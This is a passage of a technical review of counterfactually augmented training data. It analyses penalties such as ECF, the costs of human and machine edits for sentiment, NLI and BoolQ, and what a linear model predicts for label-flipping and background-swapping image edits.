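The first penalty works on whole datasets. The researchers reason that a classifier trained on the original data uses all the robust features along with the spurious ones, while one trained on CAD uses only the edited features, so each can offset the other's faults. In their linear analysis, a suitable blend of the two is closer to the ideal classifier than either one alone. In the four-feature example with only the first feature edited, the best blend puts a weight of 0.39 on the original classifier and reaches 78% accuracy when the spurious relation is lost,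 compared with 76% and 73% for the two classifiers alone. But choosing that weight requires knowing how strong the unedited robust features are relative to the spurious ones, which can't be learned from the training data.

ECF uses invariant risk minimisation rather than blending classifiers. It treats the originals and the edits as two separate environments and looks for a predictor that suits both. In practice, it multiplies the model's output by a dummy number fixed at 1 and measures the rate at which the loss in each environment would change if that number moved slightly. The penalty is the sum of the squares of these two rates, so it is zero only when the output is already well scaled for both environments.

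The second penalty compares the two texts in a counterfactual pair. A network represents each text as a list of numbers, and the final layer bases its prediction on only one direction in that representation. The penalty uses the rest of the representation as a stand-in for the spurious features. An edit should leave those features unchanged, so the penalty grows as this part of the representation differs more between a seed and its edited version.

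The table gives average accuracy on three outside sources for sentiment (SST-2, Amazon and Yelp) and on MNLI for NLI, with human-edited training data.

| Model and task | Seeds only | Seeds and edits | Seeds and edits with ECF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, sentiment | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.3% |
| BERT, sentiment | 85.4% | 88.4% | 90.1% |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | 90.3% | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| Recurrent network, NLI | 35.5% | 34.7% | 36.2% |
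| BERT, NLI | 54.3% | 63.5% | 64.7% |
| RoBERTa, NLI | 67.9% | 71.0% | 72.7% |

ECF raised every average, by 1.2 to 3.7 points. The recurrent network's NLI scores are close to the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so that row is weak evidence. The largest gain in the paper, 5.9 points, came from RoBERTa trained on reviews that a program had edited, where ECF raised the average from 81.6% to 87.5%. RoBERTa trained on the seeds alone had scored 90.3%, so ECF recovered only part of the accuracy lost to poor edits.

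The smaller gains are hard to separate from chance, because the tables don't include the variation between runs. A shorter conference paper on the same method, *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023), reports 89.0% for BERT on the human-edited reviews without ECF, and the longer paper reports 88.4%. Both report 90.1% with ECF, so the gain is 1.1 points in the shorter paper and 1.7 in the longer one.

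The two papers also describe the same-size comparison differently. The conference paper says CAD "cannot always outperform" the same amount of ordinary data, while the longer one says it generally does, except with the recurrent network on NLI. The longer paper's claim conflicts with what Huang and colleagues found for RoBERTa on MNLI.

The explanation has a more basic problem. In the paper's own model, an unedited robust feature is paired with the original label in the seeds and the opposite label in the edits, and so is a spurious feature. A penalty that favours features with a stable relation to the label across the two environments therefore can't distinguish them. ECF may well help, perhaps by limiting overconfident use of the edited features, but the analysis doesn't show that it recovers the neglected robust ones.

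Fan and colleagues compared RoBERTa's errors on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, and found that training on CAD made it worse at sentences with a complex structure. One sentence describes a film as predictable, "but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". The model trained on original data rated it positive with a probability of 0.99, the ECF model rated it positive at 0.78, and the model trained on CAD narrowly rated it negative. The researchers suggest that editors change words but seldom sentence structure, so a classifier trained on their edits becomes more sensitive to single words and less sensitive to constructions such as "predictable, but". The ECF model classified all five published examples correctly, though with less confidence than the model trained on original data. The researchers picked the five to illustrate the point, so the examples don't indicate how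 common the pattern is.

### The likeliest context isn't the only one

Label-preserving edits also have a coverage problem, which Mouli and colleagues analyse. Their example task is to predict whether a product review is helpful. The reviewer's sentiment towards the product is spurious here, so an editor should change it and keep the label "helpful".

Suppose nine reviewers in ten are straightforward and the tenth is sarcastic. Straightforward reviewers write positively about products they like and negatively about products they dislike. Sarcastic reviewers write positively about products they dislike and neutrally about products they like. An editor who receives a positive review will assume that the reviewer liked the product, and will be right 90% of the time if likes and dislikes are equally common. The editor then writes a negative version. But if the reviewer was sarcastic, the version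 with the opposite sentiment should have been neutral. The editor never writes that neutral version, so training gives the classifier no reason to treat positive and neutral reviews alike.

The proof uses a smaller case, in which the input $X = Z + 2U$ combines a spurious feature $Z$ with a background factor $U$. $Z$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and $U$ is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. An input of $X = 1$ comes from either $Z = -1$ and $U = 1$ or $Z = 1$ and $U = 0$, and the first combination is twice as likely. An editor who assumes the first combination and switches $Z$ to 1 gets $X = 3$, which teaches the classifier to treat 1 and 3 alike. An editor who assumed the second would switch $Z$ to −1 and get $X = -1$, teaching the classifier to treat 1 and −1 alike instead.

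The guessing editor's edits to all the values link 1 with 3 and −1 with −3, so the classifier can still treat the two groups differently. An editor who considered every possible context would link all four values, as full independence from $Z$ requires in this case.

Mouli and colleagues recommend showing annotators several likely contexts, or sampling contexts in proportion to their probability, instead of letting annotators assume the most obvious one. They support this with the proof and the example but trained no classifiers, so it remains unknown how much accuracy drops in practice when annotators guess the context. Their remedy resembles Joshi and He's, since both ask editors for less obvious edits.

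## What an edited example costs, by hand and by machine

Less obvious edits would probably take editors longer than ordinary ones, which are already slow. In pilot studies for the 2019 datasets, Kaushik and colleagues found that workers needed about five minutes to revise a review and four minutes to revise a sentence. The sentence edits changed only about three words of a short hypothesis, so most of the four minutes presumably went on reading the pair and thinking of a change that would produce the required label.

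Workers earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check of another worker's sentence pair. At the pilot speeds, the revision pay comes to $7.80 an hour for reviews and $9.75 for sentences, above the US federal minimum wage, as the researchers intended. The whole study cost $10,778.14, and the finished datasets contain 2,440 edited reviews and 9,064 edited sentence pairs, so each edited example in them cost about 94 cents. This excludes the researchers' time, including the four weeks in which they inspected every review.

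The rates don't quite add up to the reported total. Paying $0.65 for each of 5,000 review edits and 10,000 sentence edits, plus three checks for every sentence pair, would have cost $14,250. If one payment of $0.65 covered both edits in a sentence task, the cost falls to $11,000, close to the reported total, but workers at the pilot speed would then have earned less than $5 an hour. The 94 cents is the safer figure because it depends only on the total.

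Using ordinary film reviews instead of edited ones cost almost nothing, because the IMDb dataset already had 25,000 labelled training reviews. The same-size control used 3,400 of them. Editing can save money only where ordinary labelled examples are scarce or expensive.

### A budget for edited questions

The cost ratio is the cost of editing an existing example divided by the cost of making a new one. Khashabi and colleagues designed their BoolQ experiments around it. They set the price of a new question at 1 and the price of an edited question at $r$. A cluster of $c$ questions contains one seed and $c-1$ edits, so a budget $b$ buys $C$ clusters, where

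$$b = (1 + (c-1)r)\,C$$

With a budget of 1,500 and clusters of four, the formula gives these approximate numbers:

| Cost ratio | Price of a cluster | Clusters | Questions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1,150 | 4,600 |
| 0.33 | 2.0 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 540 | 2,140 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 375 | 1,500 |

The same budget always buys 1,500 unrelated questions, so the clustered set is never smaller than the ordinary one. It has fewer seeds, though, and only a quarter as many at a ratio of 1.

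Khashabi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on sets with edited questions and sets of new questions, averaging the results over five random samples. They tested it on 339 BoolQ questions that experts had edited, 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, and the original BoolQ test set. They conclude that edits are better value when an edit costs at most about 0.6 times as much as a new question, and that edits do about as well as new questions when the two cost the same.

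The size of the gain at a ratio of 0.6 is unclear. The abstract gives 9% on the expert-edited questions and 4.5% on MultiRC, while a figure caption in the same paper gives 3–5%. At a ratio of 0.33, where the budget buys 40% more questions, the text gives about 10% and 5%. The MultiRC test is also small, so the 4.5% gain, if that means percentage points, is about 12 questions.

A second experiment helps to explain where the gains come from. With the total fixed at 3,700 questions, accuracy on two of the three tests hardly changed as clusters grew from one question to four. With free edits and 1,000 clusters, accuracy rose steadily as the set grew from 1,000 questions to 4,000. So in sets of this size, an edited question improved accuracy about as much as a new one, and cheap edits helped because the budget bought more questions. When an edit costs 0.6 to 1 times as much as a new question,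 the budget buys at most 43% more questions, which may be too few for a visible gain.

Edits seem to be less useful in larger sets. In an appendix, Khashabi and colleagues report training RoBERTa on all 9,727 questions in their edited training set, on the similarly sized original BoolQ training set, and on both together.

| Training questions | Original BoolQ test | Edited BoolQ test | Expert-edited test | MultiRC |
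|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.1% | 68.7% | 71.1% | 70.3% |
| Edited | 78.6% | 78.4% | 69.3% | 76.5% |
| Both | 85.5% | 81.1% | 76.4% | 78.8% |

Training on the edited set lowered the score on ordinary BoolQ questions by 7.5 points and raised it on MultiRC by 6.2. It also gave slightly lower scores than training on the original set on the expert edits, which are the paper's test of robustness. Training on the combined set gave good results on every test, but that set is larger than either part. Khashabi and colleagues expect larger clusters to help only up to a point, because the versions of a question become too similar.

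Khashabi and colleagues' estimate that an edited question cost 0.33 times as much as a new one is weak. They spent $0.20 per edited question, but they didn't know what a BoolQ question had cost, so they assumed $0.60 as typical for a writing task. The BoolQ questions came from Google searches, so nobody was paid to write them. The cost came from finding passages and answers for them, and it could have been more or less than $0.60 per question. Khashabi and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation may not hold for datasets that start from existing questions.

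### Is it cheaper to edit a sentence than to write one?

Measurements for NLI don't favour editing. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) compared five ways of having professional annotators produce sentence pairs. In the baseline, annotators read a premise and wrote three hypotheses from scratch, one for each label. In two variants, they were given text to edit, a copy of the premise in one and a similar sentence from Wikipedia in the other. The researchers expected editing to save typing and time.

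All five methods took three to four minutes per prompt, or 60 to 80 seconds per sentence pair for the baseline and the two editing variants. Evidently, typing didn't take up most of that time. On this evidence the cost ratio is about 1, well above the 0.6 at which Khashabi and colleagues found clear savings.

Having annotators start from a copy of the premise improved the data by largely removing the link between negation and contradiction that exists in MNLI. But models trained on the edited sets did not transfer better to eight other language tasks, and the baseline reliably gave the best results. The order of the methods should have put the baseline at a slight disadvantage, because annotators had received more feedback by the time they reached the later ones.

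This procedure differed somewhat from CAD's. The annotators started from an unlabelled sentence, could delete it entirely, and were not told to change as little as possible. The transfer tests also measured how useful NLI data are as preparation for other tasks, not whether an NLI classifier relies on the wrong cues. The timing result is more relevant, and requiring minimal changes would probably not have made the annotators faster.

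Pay rates suggest that editing an example costs more than writing a new one. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) paid $0.40 for each new hypothesis about a news sentence and $0.30 for each one about a Wikipedia sentence, which is 1.6 and 1.2 minutes of work at their target of $15 an hour. Their total budgets come to about 60 and 48 cents per example. The 2019 study spent 94 cents per surviving edited example, about 1.6 to 2 times as much.

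With a ratio between 1.6 and 2, the formula implies that the 2019 training set of sentence pairs, which has 1,666 clusters of five, cost as much as 12,000 to 15,000 new pairs. Huang and colleagues found that it had no advantage on MNLI over only 8,300 ordinary pairs, so a comparison at equal cost would presumably have favored the ordinary pairs. The estimate is rough, because the 94 cents covers reviews as well as sentence pairs and the studies hired different workers. Paying the 2019 editors $15 an hour would have raised the ratio further.

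Cheaper examples can be less useful for training, however. Vania and colleagues also used software to find pairs of similar sentences and paid people only to label them, at 15 to 17.5 cents each, so the same money bought about twice as many examples. For news text, RoBERTa averaged 52.8% across nine test sets after training on these pairs, compared with 56.6% after training on the smaller set of written ones. For Wikipedia text, the two methods scored about the same (53.8% and 53.6%), and a third method, based on translated sentences, scored 48.7%. Word overlap predicted the label much more strongly in the software-found pairs than in the written ones, which may be one reason they were less useful for training.

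### Programs that write the edits

A program can produce an edit for very little, but some of its edits fail. If generating an edit costs $g$, checking it costs $k$, and a share $s$ of the edits pass the check, then

$$\text{cost of one usable edit} = \frac{g + k}{s}$$

The style-transfer programs that Kaushik and colleagues tested in their follow-up paper were cheap, but their output beat the same-size control in only eight of 48 comparisons, and those eight wins are weaker evidence than they look. Four came from the recurrent network on Twitter posts, where the control scored 50.7%, about the same as guessing. Two more came from BERT on Twitter, where the control scored lower than BERT trained on half as many reviews. The last two came from BERT on Yelp, with margins of 0.2 and 0.4 points.

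*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) splits the work between a program and people. The program is GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned on pairs of related sentences from several datasets. A user can choose the kind of change, such as a negation or a deletion, and where to make it. But the program isn't designed to produce text with a particular label, so people still have to label the results, as *AutoCAD* (2022) points out.

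Wu and colleagues report that Polyjuice reduces annotation effort by about 70% compared with manual editing. If the same saving applied to the four minutes that a sentence edit took in the 2019 pilot, an edit would take 1.2 minutes, about as long as workers in the study by Vania and colleagues needed to write a new hypothesis. For NLI, editing with Polyjuice would therefore still not save time over writing new hypotheses.

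Other programs try to flip the label without human help. Wang and Culotta (2021) find the words that seem to determine a sentence's sentiment and replace them with antonyms. Yang and co-authors (2021), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Automatically Generated Counterfactuals for Sentiment Analysis*, delete or replace such words and keep the versions closest to the original. Howard and colleagues show how these methods go wrong. In a sentence calling a motorcycle the worst part of a game, Yang and co-authors' program deleted "worst", which left no opinion. In a sentence about a film that tried to show racism was bad, Wang and Culotta's program produced the phrase "racism was best".

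Howard and colleagues' own method, NeuroCounterfactuals, has no minimal-edit rule. It extracts the things a sentence is about, such as "movie" and "plot devices", but not the words that express an opinion. A search procedure then makes a GPT-2 model, which Liu and co-authors (2021) had fine-tuned only on text with the opposite sentiment, write a new sentence containing the extracted words. The new sentence starts with either the original's first word or its longest neutral opening. For the motorcycle sentence, the version that keeps the longest neutral opening produced "The motorcycle is the best part of the film, and it's a game changer."

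Howard and colleagues tested the edits as training data for RoBERTa, using single sentences from IMDb reviews. Every condition had 8,173 training examples, all of them original sentences in the control and 2,203 of them edits in the others. They trained each model 30 times. They also read 50 edits from each program, without knowing which program had written them, and judged whether the sentiment had changed.

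| Source of the 2,203 edits | Share that flipped | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Yang and co-authors | 24% | 77.0% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Wang and Culotta | 28% | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, first word kept | 40% | 78.9% | 94.9% | 91.8% |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, neutral opening kept | 46% | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| People (the 2019 edits) | | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

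Because the training sets were the same size, the differences come from the editing. NeuroCounterfactuals and the human edits each gained about 1.5 points on Amazon. On Twitter, NeuroCounterfactuals gained up to 1 point, while the human edits gained 2.4. No method improved results much on Yelp. The two programs that made minimal edits mostly did worse than no edits.

The flip rates are low. Even the best program failed on 54% of the sampled edits, although Howard and colleagues also counted ungrammatical sentences as failures, and a sample of 50 leaves a margin of about 14 points either way. It also produced nothing for many seeds, writing 4,732 edits for 8,173 seeds. It needs a neutral opening of at least four words or punctuation marks, which rules out a sentence like "Awful, despicable, unpleasant". If 46% of the edits flipped, 100 seeds would yield about 27 usable pairs.

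Computing time was a small part of the cost. Howard and colleagues generated their edits in 75 minutes on 32 graphics processors, or 40 processor-hours. That is 30 seconds of processor time per edit if the run produced only the 4,732 edits with neutral openings, and 12 seconds if it produced both versions. At an assumed rent of $1 per processor-hour, each edit costs less than a cent. Training the classifier added 11 to 15 minutes on one processor. The method was too slow for whole reviews, so they worked with single sentences.

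Checking edits costs much more than generating them. At the 2019 study's rate of $0.15 per check, a usable edit from the best program costs about $0.33 with one checker and $0.98 with three, the number that study used. The three-checker cost is only slightly less than the $1.10 it costs to write a sentence edit by hand and have it checked three times. For the program with a flip rate of 24%, a usable edit costs $1.88 with three checkers.

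Howard and colleagues avoided this expense by training on unchecked edits. About 15% of the training set must have had a wrong label or bad grammar, but accuracy still rose. For sentiment, checking may therefore not be worth the cost. The result is harder to extend to NLI, where a small change of wording can make an edit neutral instead of contradictory.

Leaving the text free to change can lower accuracy. Howard and colleagues found that their tightest edits, which stayed closer to the original, gave equal or slightly better accuracy than their loosest ones on the edited tests and on Twitter and Amazon. When they removed the requirement to keep the extracted words, accuracy fell on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews. Writing more edits per seed, which raised the total from 4,732 to 7,489, helped on expert-edited reviews but not on Amazon, where accuracy levelled off. The extra edits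 cost under a cent each, so the limit was their benefit rather than their price.

### Edits from large language models

Newer methods ask a general-purpose language model for the edit, so nobody has to train a generator for each sentiment. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) gives the model a text and its label and asks for the smallest change that would reverse the label. In the paper's example, the model changes "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." The sentiment flips, but only "The movie was" and "and" remain from the original. A person could have flipped it by changing three or four words and kept the mention of the audience.

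Letting the model try again can produce more flips. *iFlip* gives the model written feedback after each attempt and reports flip rates over as many as 15 rounds. A language model also writes the feedback, which the paper notes makes inference substantially slower. In the formula, repeated attempts raise both $s$ and $g$. This is worthwhile if a person checks every edit, because the checker is paid even when an edit fails, but not if nobody checks.

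Even the pass rate depends on who checks the edits. In *Truth or Twist?*, people judged that every machine-written counterfactual from SNLI had flipped the label, while language models acting as judges accepted fewer. The paper suggests that the inserted keywords strongly influenced the human annotators. New annotators who did not see the originals upheld the intended label in about 83% of the human-written sentence pairs from 2019. A flip rate of 100% may therefore reflect lenient judging more than good edits.

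Some automatic methods also depend on human edits. *CORE* trained its search model on the 1,700 edited reviews from 2019, which cost at least $1,100 at $0.65 each, and then searched about 8 million sentences for material. Applying it to a new task would first require a comparable set of human edits, a fixed cost worth paying only if the program then writes many more edited examples.

The value of these edits is as uncertain as their cost, because neither *iFlip* nor *Truth or Twist?* includes a same-size control. The largest gains from machine edits over such a control are still the 1.5 points on Amazon and one point or less on Twitter reported in 2022.

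### The price of a usable image pair

The same formula applies to images, but with different values. The 12 to 30 seconds per edit is the time GPT-2 takes to write one sentence, and the 46% is for flipping that sentence's sentiment. An image generator has a different running time and fails in different ways, such as distorting the animal, changing the background along with the object, or leaving the class unchanged.

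Only the pay for a human judgement can reasonably stand in. If a judge gets $0.15 per image, as for a sentence pair, these are the checking costs for one usable edit of a photograph that already has a label:

| Share of edits that pass | One judge | Three judges |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.17 | $0.50 |
| 50% | $0.30 | $0.90 |
| 25% | $0.60 | $1.80 |

The generation cost, divided by the same share, is extra. These prices are not based on measured generation times, discard rates or checking wages for images, so they show only how quickly failed edits add to the cost. Judging a photograph may be quicker than judging a sentence pair, which would lower every price in the table.

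The kind of edit affects how much checking it needs. When software only swaps the background, as Roder and Schweighofer's does, the label stays the same, so a judge would only have to look for damage. When an edit is meant to flip the label, someone has to confirm the new class. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* trains on failed flips under their original label, which raises the share of usable images.

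Whether edited examples save money depends on the price of an ordinary example, which can be very low for images. If unlabelled photographs are plentiful, a new example costs one judgement, or $0.15. A checked edit also needs at least one judgement, so it costs at least as much as a new example, however fast the generator is. For BoolQ, edits won because the budget bought more of them. In this case, it can buy more edits than new examples only if people skip the checking.

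Editing makes more sense when the photographs that a classifier needs are rare. In Waterbirds, 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The dataset's makers chose that share, but if it held in a large set of unlabelled photographs, finding one waterbird on land would take about 86 judgements and cost $12.84, far more than any price in the table. With one judge per image and negligible generation costs, editing is cheaper than searching whenever the share of edits that pass is larger than the share of photographs that already show the wanted combination. The share of photographs is 1.2% for waterbirds on land and 73% for landbirds on land.

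## What the text results predict for two kinds of image edit

Nearly all the text results come from edits that flip the label, but the linear model also covers edits that preserve it, such as background swaps. The model can therefore indicate which of the text results to expect from each kind of image edit.

### Four features of a photograph

Suppose a classifier has to tell two bird species apart. Shape and markings are robust features, with averages of 0.6 and 0.8. The background and a watermark are spurious features, with averages of 0.8 and 0.6, perhaps because the species live in different places and one agency supplied most of the photographs of one species. These averages are the same as in the earlier four-feature example, so training without edits gives the same weights of 0.20, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.20.

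An editor now redraws each bird with the other species' shape, changes the label and leaves the rest alone. As in the earlier case of editing only the first robust feature, shape gets a weight of 0.44 and the other three features get zero. The model then uses neither spurious cue, and nobody had to identify those cues, but it also doesn't use the markings, the better of the two robust cues.

A background swap removes only the model's reliance on the background. The editor copies each photograph, gives the copy the other species' usual background and keeps the label. Across the originals and copies, the background is uncorrelated with the label and the other features, so its weight is zero. Shape, markings and watermark are as correlated with the label as before. Their squared averages add up to 1.36, so each one's weight is its average divided by 2.36, which gives 0.25, 0.34 and 0.25.

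After the background swap, the two robust weights are slightly below the ideal classifier's, which adds 0.012 to the error. The watermark's weight adds its square, 0.065. The total is 0.076, compared with 0.167 without edits.

| Edit | Weights (shape, markings, background, watermark) | Error | Accuracy: spurious relation kept | Lost | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20, 0.27, 0.27, 0.20 | 0.167 | 92% | 76% | 50% |
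| Shape changed, label flipped | 0.44, 0, 0, 0 | 0.235 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Background swapped, label kept | 0.25, 0.34, 0, 0.25 | 0.076 | 88% | 80% | 71% |
| Watermark swapped, label kept | 0.23, 0.30, 0.30, 0 | 0.121 | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| Both robust features changed, or both spurious ones swapped | 0.30, 0.40, 0, 0 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Label-flipping edits must therefore cover every robust feature, and label-preserving edits every spurious one. If they do, both lead to the same classifier. If they don't, the errors are

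$$\text{label-flipping: } \frac{m}{2(2-m)} \qquad\qquad \text{label-preserving: } \frac{b}{2(2+b)}$$

where *m* adds up the squared averages of the robust features that the edits miss, and *b* does the same for the spurious features. Both formulas assume that each group's squared averages total 1.

The conditions for the two kinds of edit are symmetric, but partly meeting them has different effects. Label-preserving edits give an error below 0.167 if they cover any spurious feature. Label-flipping edits do better than no edits only if they cover more than half of the robust signal.

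The result for the swap depends on every copy getting the opposite background. If the copies instead get backgrounds drawn at random from both classes and the originals stay in the training set, the link between background and label is only halved, and the background's weight falls only to 0.11. Roder and Schweighofer choose the background type at random for each pasted image. That breaks the link in the pasted images, but not in any unedited images used for training alongside them.

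Erasing the object, as Chang and colleagues did with the cat, is a hybrid. It removes every robust feature inside the outline, both shape and markings, but puts nothing in their place. With two classes, labelling an erased picture "not this species" means labelling it as the other species. If the erased features become pure noise, the weights are 0.22, 0.29, −0.07 and −0.05. The background counts slightly against its usual species because the erased pictures show it only with the other species' label. Accuracy is 83% when the spurious relation is lost, close to the ideal classifier's 84%.

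The way the hole is filled also matters. One fill that Chang and colleagues tried repeats a rectangle of background across the hole, and a network might learn that repeated tiles mean "not cat". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025), which also uses both foreground and background edits, includes a fill that shuffles the region's pixels. A shuffled bird keeps its colours, so if colour helps to identify the species, the image still contains a robust cue even though its label has changed.

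### Which text results carry over

The figures above are derived from a model with four independent features. They suggest how far each text finding should extend to images, but they are not evidence about photographs.

The problem of narrow edits also applies to label-flipping image edits. RoBERTa trained on edits that insert words did badly on edits that replace words, and a classifier trained only on images with redrawn shapes should likewise do badly on species that differ only in markings. More images from the same generator shouldn't help if the generator keeps changing the same feature.

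*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) builds in this narrowness deliberately. It composes each picture from separate networks for shape, texture and background, and gives each network a randomly chosen class. A classifier then learns to predict the class given to one of the networks, which makes it ignore what the others produce. This covers the background completely, but a classifier trained to predict the shape network's class ignores texture as well. In the four-feature example, it ends up with the same 0.44 on shape and nothing on markings. Whether that is a success depends on whether texture is a legitimate cue for the task.

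Background swaps have the reverse coverage problem. The classifier keeps its robust features, but it also keeps every spurious feature that nobody thought to vary. Joshi and He make a related point that label-preserving edits stop a model from being too sensitive to changes, while label-flipping edits correct a model that isn't sensitive enough. Adding more backgrounds doesn't address the watermark, just as adding more negations didn't help with numbers. Cropping out the background didn't close the gap between old and new camera-trap locations, so real photographs probably have many other features that would need to be varied.

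Partial coverage can also do harm. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) discusses the "Whac-a-Mole" effect, reported in 2023, in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another. Something similar happens in the linear model, where the background swap raises the watermark's weight from 0.20 to 0.25. The weights of shape and markings rise by the same proportion, but the background can no longer offset the watermark. If the watermark's relation to the label reverses at test time while the background's holds, accuracy is 82% without edits and 71% after the swap.

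*MiMu* (2025) gives some evidence on how real networks treat the same two cues. It trained classifiers on images with a background shortcut, a watermark shortcut or both, then tested them with random backgrounds and watermarks. Networks trained with only the background shortcut did worst, and those trained with only the watermark shortcut did best. Those trained with both fell in between and relied less on the background. The linear model also predicts a smaller background weight when a watermark is added (0.27 instead of 0.30), but it wrongly predicts lower accuracy with both shortcuts (76%) than with either alone (78% or 80%). This error is a reason not to take its percentages literally.

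Some text results are weak evidence about images. The null result of Huang and colleagues comes from label-flipping edits made by paid workers, so it doesn't predict a null result for background swaps. Negation and word overlap have no obvious counterparts in photographs, but an editor who makes the same change to many images also creates a pattern. The reason for using a same-size control applies to any augmented set, whether or not the edits change the label.

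### How to measure a small change to an image

A researcher can measure a text edit by counting the words an editor replaced. Images have no equivalent unit. A generator may change every pixel imperceptibly, or remove a bird's beak and leave almost every pixel unchanged. Defining a minimal image edit therefore requires either a distance between the two images or a mask outlining the region that may change.

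The simplest distance is L1, the sum or average of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure how far an image editor's output is from the input when the editor is asked to change nothing, and when it is asked to make a change and then undo it. The paper also uses LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal representations, to judge whether the subject still looks like itself, and a separate classifier to check that the requested attribute changed. These tests can expose an editor that makes unintended changes, but a single distance between two images doesn't show whether the change was in the bird or in the lake.

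A limit on distance may also select the wrong change. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, note that methods with an L1 limit still produce colour shifts, distorted shapes and new spurious attributes. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, report that some generators are biased towards features that occupy few pixels. A pixel limit favours removing a watermark over replacing a landscape because it changes fewer pixels, whatever the classifier relies on.

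Qiao and colleagues add two safeguards. They train an extra classifier on the features they take to be spurious and penalise edits that alter its output. Then they compute a pixel mask of where the image should change and use inpainting, which fills in selected regions, to help preserve the rest of the original. The first safeguard assumes that causal and spurious factors are independent, which is awkward here because a spurious feature causes trouble precisely when it accompanies the causal one in the training data.

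Pixel change outside a mask is easier to interpret than a distance. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing*, used a segmentation program to outline the target of each instruction and measured the average pixel change outside it. On 600 examples, the editing model FLUX.1 Kontext scored 0.204. After they trained it specifically to avoid unrequested changes, it scored 0.187, only 8.4% lower. The researchers acknowledge that the measure depends on the outline being right and that it measures changes in pixels, not in meaning.

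Their training experiments also show why an editor needs two goals. When they rewarded the model only for carrying out instructions, it over-edited, and its average quality score fell from 5.21 to 4.09 out of 10. When they rewarded it only for leaving everything else unchanged, it learned to output noise. The 2019 instructions for editing film reviews included both goals, requiring the text to fit the label and forbidding unnecessary changes.

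A mask can't isolate a spurious feature that isn't a region of the image, such as an object's size. Bender and colleagues had a classifier sort microscope images of ovarian follicles into "primordial" and "growing" types. The number of inner cell layers determines the type, but growing follicles also tend to be bigger, and a rule based on size alone would classify 82% of the 1,507 images correctly. Size and cell layers belong to the same object, so an editor who wants to vary size must redraw the follicle without adding or removing a layer.

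### Changes that nobody asked for

Someone editing a review can keep its genre the same by leaving the words that indicate it alone. An image-editing model regenerates all or much of the picture, and anything in it may change. In examples from Chen and colleagues, an instruction to add glasses also alters a person's hair and skin, recolouring a car redraws the background, and removing a sign changes the lighting.

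In the linear model, random drift would be mostly harmless, but drift that follows the label is harmful. Suppose a generator turns a landbird into a waterbird, changing shape and markings correctly, and also moves it to a lake. The background then changes with the label in every pair, so the edits do nothing to separate the two, and the background's weight is 0.30, slightly more than without edits. If the generator moves the bird in only a share *q* of the edits, the background keeps that share of its original link to the label. The worst case is when the generator changes shape and background but not markings. The weights become 0.30 on shape, 0.40 on background and zero on the other two features, and accuracy when the spurious relation is lost is 64%, compared with 76% without edits.

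Generators could drift this way because they learned from photographs in which waterbirds are mostly on water. Rasal and colleagues argue that generators guided only by text prompts rely on correlations in their training data, so a minor edit also causes spurious changes. They make this argument in their discussion of the work's impact and did not measure the effect.

*Causal-Adapter* (2025) comes closer to a test. It compared ways of steering a fixed text-to-image model on photographs of faces and on brain scans. Methods that relied on text prompts could not make fine adjustments to a continuous quantity, such as the volume of the brain's ventricles, and often altered unrelated attributes. The evidence is a small set of example edits, which shows that the problem occurs but not how often. None of these studies measured how much of the unrequested change matches the correlations in the generator's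 training data, which the linear model needs.

Some unrequested changes are desirable. *Causal-Adapter* is designed so that making a face older also affects its beard and baldness, because age influences both. In the bird example, a generator that changes the markings whenever it changes the shape covers both robust features, which human editors told to make minimal changes seldom did. The difficulty is getting the generator to change the markings along with the shape without also changing the lake. *Causal-Adapter* handles this by requiring a person to write down in advance, as a graph of which attributes cause which, the knowledge that people editing text applied without thinking.

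Benchmarks for image editors have begun to score unrequested changes separately. *GEditBench v2* (2026) includes a task that compares two edits of the same picture only on how well they preserve the areas outside the instruction. This helps in choosing an editor, but it doesn't establish that an original and its edit are a clean enough pair for training, since the better of two edits may still contain unrequested changes.

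### Who decides whether the new label is true

Bender and colleagues make checking the label a step in training. They use the same "teacher" method as *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*: a generator alters an image until the current classifier changes its answer, and failed flips go into the training set under their original label. (Bender and colleagues' text describes adding the successful flips too, while their algorithm adds only the failed ones.)

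A failed flip is useful because it is a label-preserving edit of something the classifier relied on. In one of their examples, most blond people in the training photographs are women. When asked to turn a blond woman into someone the classifier considers not blond, the generator sometimes produces a blond man, whom the teacher labels blond. This adds a rare combination to the training set without anyone having to list gender as a spurious feature. It eases the coverage requirement for label-preserving edits, but only for cues that the classifier currently uses and the generator can change.

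Mistakes by the teacher can undo the benefit. Suppose that in a share *f* of the edits, the generator changes the background instead of the bird, and the teacher accepts the new label anyway. By the same arithmetic as before, the robust features keep 1 − *f* of their link with the label, and the background keeps *f* of its link. If every edit failed this way, the classifier would learn only the background.

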